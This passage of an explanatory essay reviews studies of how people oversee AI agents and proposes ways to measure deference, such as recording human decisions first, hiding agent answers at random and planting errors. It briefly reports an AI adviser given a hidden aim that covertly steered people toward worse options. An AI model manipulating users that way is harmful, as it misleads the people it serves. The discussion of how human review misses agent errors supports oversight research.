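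*The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that used choices with better and worse answers. In it, 233 people rated their options in financial or emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI adviser. When the adviser had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, the odds that people preferred that option were roughly five to eight times higher. Most participants still called those advisers helpful. However, choosing a fitness tracker is very different from checking work in one's own profession.

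### Whether reviewers find errors

*Looks Fine to Me* comes closer to professional review. After the interviews, the study had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In a matched comparison, each missed defect would be a shared error, since the person and the agent would submit the same faulty code.

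Participants improved from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. They saw how their first solutions had done before starting the second round, so feedback and practice may both have helped. A visible failure seems to have helped only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.

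*Looks Fine to Me* found that advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but it found no link between fixing defects and experience of using agents. People also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of that time presumably went into the repair.

Improving review by changing how an agent's work is displayed may be difficult. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants could watch the agent and step in as it worked. When they asked it how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In the second, participants reviewed finished runs with three kinds of summary, and found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Those who accepted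 a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had been reasonable.

The researchers then built a display that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster than with the old display, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18, which the researchers don't consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, their confidence in the agent's answer was 0.85 standard deviations higher than with the old display. The study had 12 participants, so it could have missed a useful gain in accuracy. Still, a company that judged the display by users' confidence would have overrated it.

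Finished work can be just as misleading. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often left parts unfinished so they could check the agent's output.

### How deference inflates agreement

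Suppose a person who decides alone agrees with the agent on a share $q$ of cases. If the person sees the agent's answer first and simply adopts it on a share $t$ of all cases, whatever the case, the agreement rate becomes

$$A = q + t(1-q)$$

The clerk who judges refunds is wrong on 8% of cases when working alone. The table shows what happens if the clerk adopts the agent's answer 72% of the time, first with the agent that is wrong on 5% of cases and then with a much worse one. It assumes that the clerk's errors are independent of the agent's when they work separately. The 72% comes from decisions without a right answer, so real clerks with a clear refund policy would probably defer less.

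| Agent's error rate | Agreement, clerk decides alone | Agreement, clerk sees the answer | Clerk's error rate after seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.8% | 96.6% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 75.2% | 93.1% | 16.6% |

Deferring to the good agent makes the clerk more accurate, but it also hides the agent's mistakes. The two then disagree on only about 34 of 1,000 cases, and these disagreements reveal 13 of the agent's 50 errors, compared with 46 when the clerk decides alone.

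When the clerk sees the bad agent's answers, the clerk makes twice as many errors as before, yet agrees with that agent more often than an independent clerk agrees with the good one. If a company let agents act alone once they reached 90% agreement, both agents would qualify if the clerk saw their answers, but neither would if the clerk decided alone. The supervisors in Google's patient-intake trial also read each proposed diagnosis before editing it, so whether they accepted a diagnosis was not an independent estimate of its accuracy.

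### Recording the human decision first

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports, from a review of earlier research, that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The simplest remedy is to lock the clerk's decision before showing them the agent's answer. The clerk can still revise the decision afterwards, but the organiser compares the agent's answer with the locked version. The agent also shouldn't see the clerk's decision before answering.

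The lock matters because people who form a view first may still abandon it. The analyst with the 40-minute plan gave way on both disputed points, and only the written plan would show an overseer what the analyst had thought beforehand. Overseers still need this record under blind adjudication, because the agent's written reasons can sway even a judge who doesn't know which decision the agent made.

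This remedy takes the most working time, because the clerk has to do every case in full and the agent saves no time. A company can reduce the extra work by applying the remedy to a random sample of cases. Clerks may also put little effort into a first answer that they expect to revise.

Long tasks are harder because the choices come up during the work. The agent would have to stop at each one and ask for the analyst's view before giving its own. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest doing this or having the agent present the best argument for each option, but their trial doesn't show how well either would work.

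### Withholding the agent's answer at random

An organiser can instead hide the agent's answer on a random share of cases, as in Dane County. Shadow mode is the extreme version, in which the person never sees it. The hidden cases give $q$ and the others give $A$, so the organiser can estimate the rate of deference:

$$t = \frac{A-q}{1-q}$$

In Dane County, agreement rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, which gives a rate of about 19%. The same formula gives 72% for the Anthropic trial, where $q$ is 50% by design. The tasks are too different to conclude that judges are more independent than analysts.

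The clerk loses the agent's help on the hidden cases, which would add about two errors per 100 hidden refunds with the good agent in the example. An agreement rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points when it is based on 100 such cases and about 3 points when it is based on 400, so a small shop may need months to get a useful figure.

The clerk may also take extra care when the agent's answer is hidden, which would make the baseline look too good. Over time the bias could go the other way. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires, so after a year the hidden cases may measure the work of clerks who are out of practice.

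### Assigning leans and planting errors

Assigning the agent's lean at random, as in the Anthropic trial, measures deference without needing a reference standard or a group that works alone. The method is suitable only where either option is acceptable, which an expert has to confirm for each decision. Precision is also limited, since even with 50 analysts making four decisions each, the confidence interval for the flip rate was 23 percentage points wide.

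If a refund has one correct outcome, a random lean would be wrong half the time. The organiser can instead plant a few errors, as the Python experiment did, and count how many the reviewer catches. Someone must correct any the reviewer misses before they reach a customer.

Both methods require the organiser to conceal something from staff. Reviewers who learn about it later may distrust even the agent's good advice. Warning them that some cases will be tests is more honest, but they may then check more carefully than usual, and the measured rate of deference would be too low.
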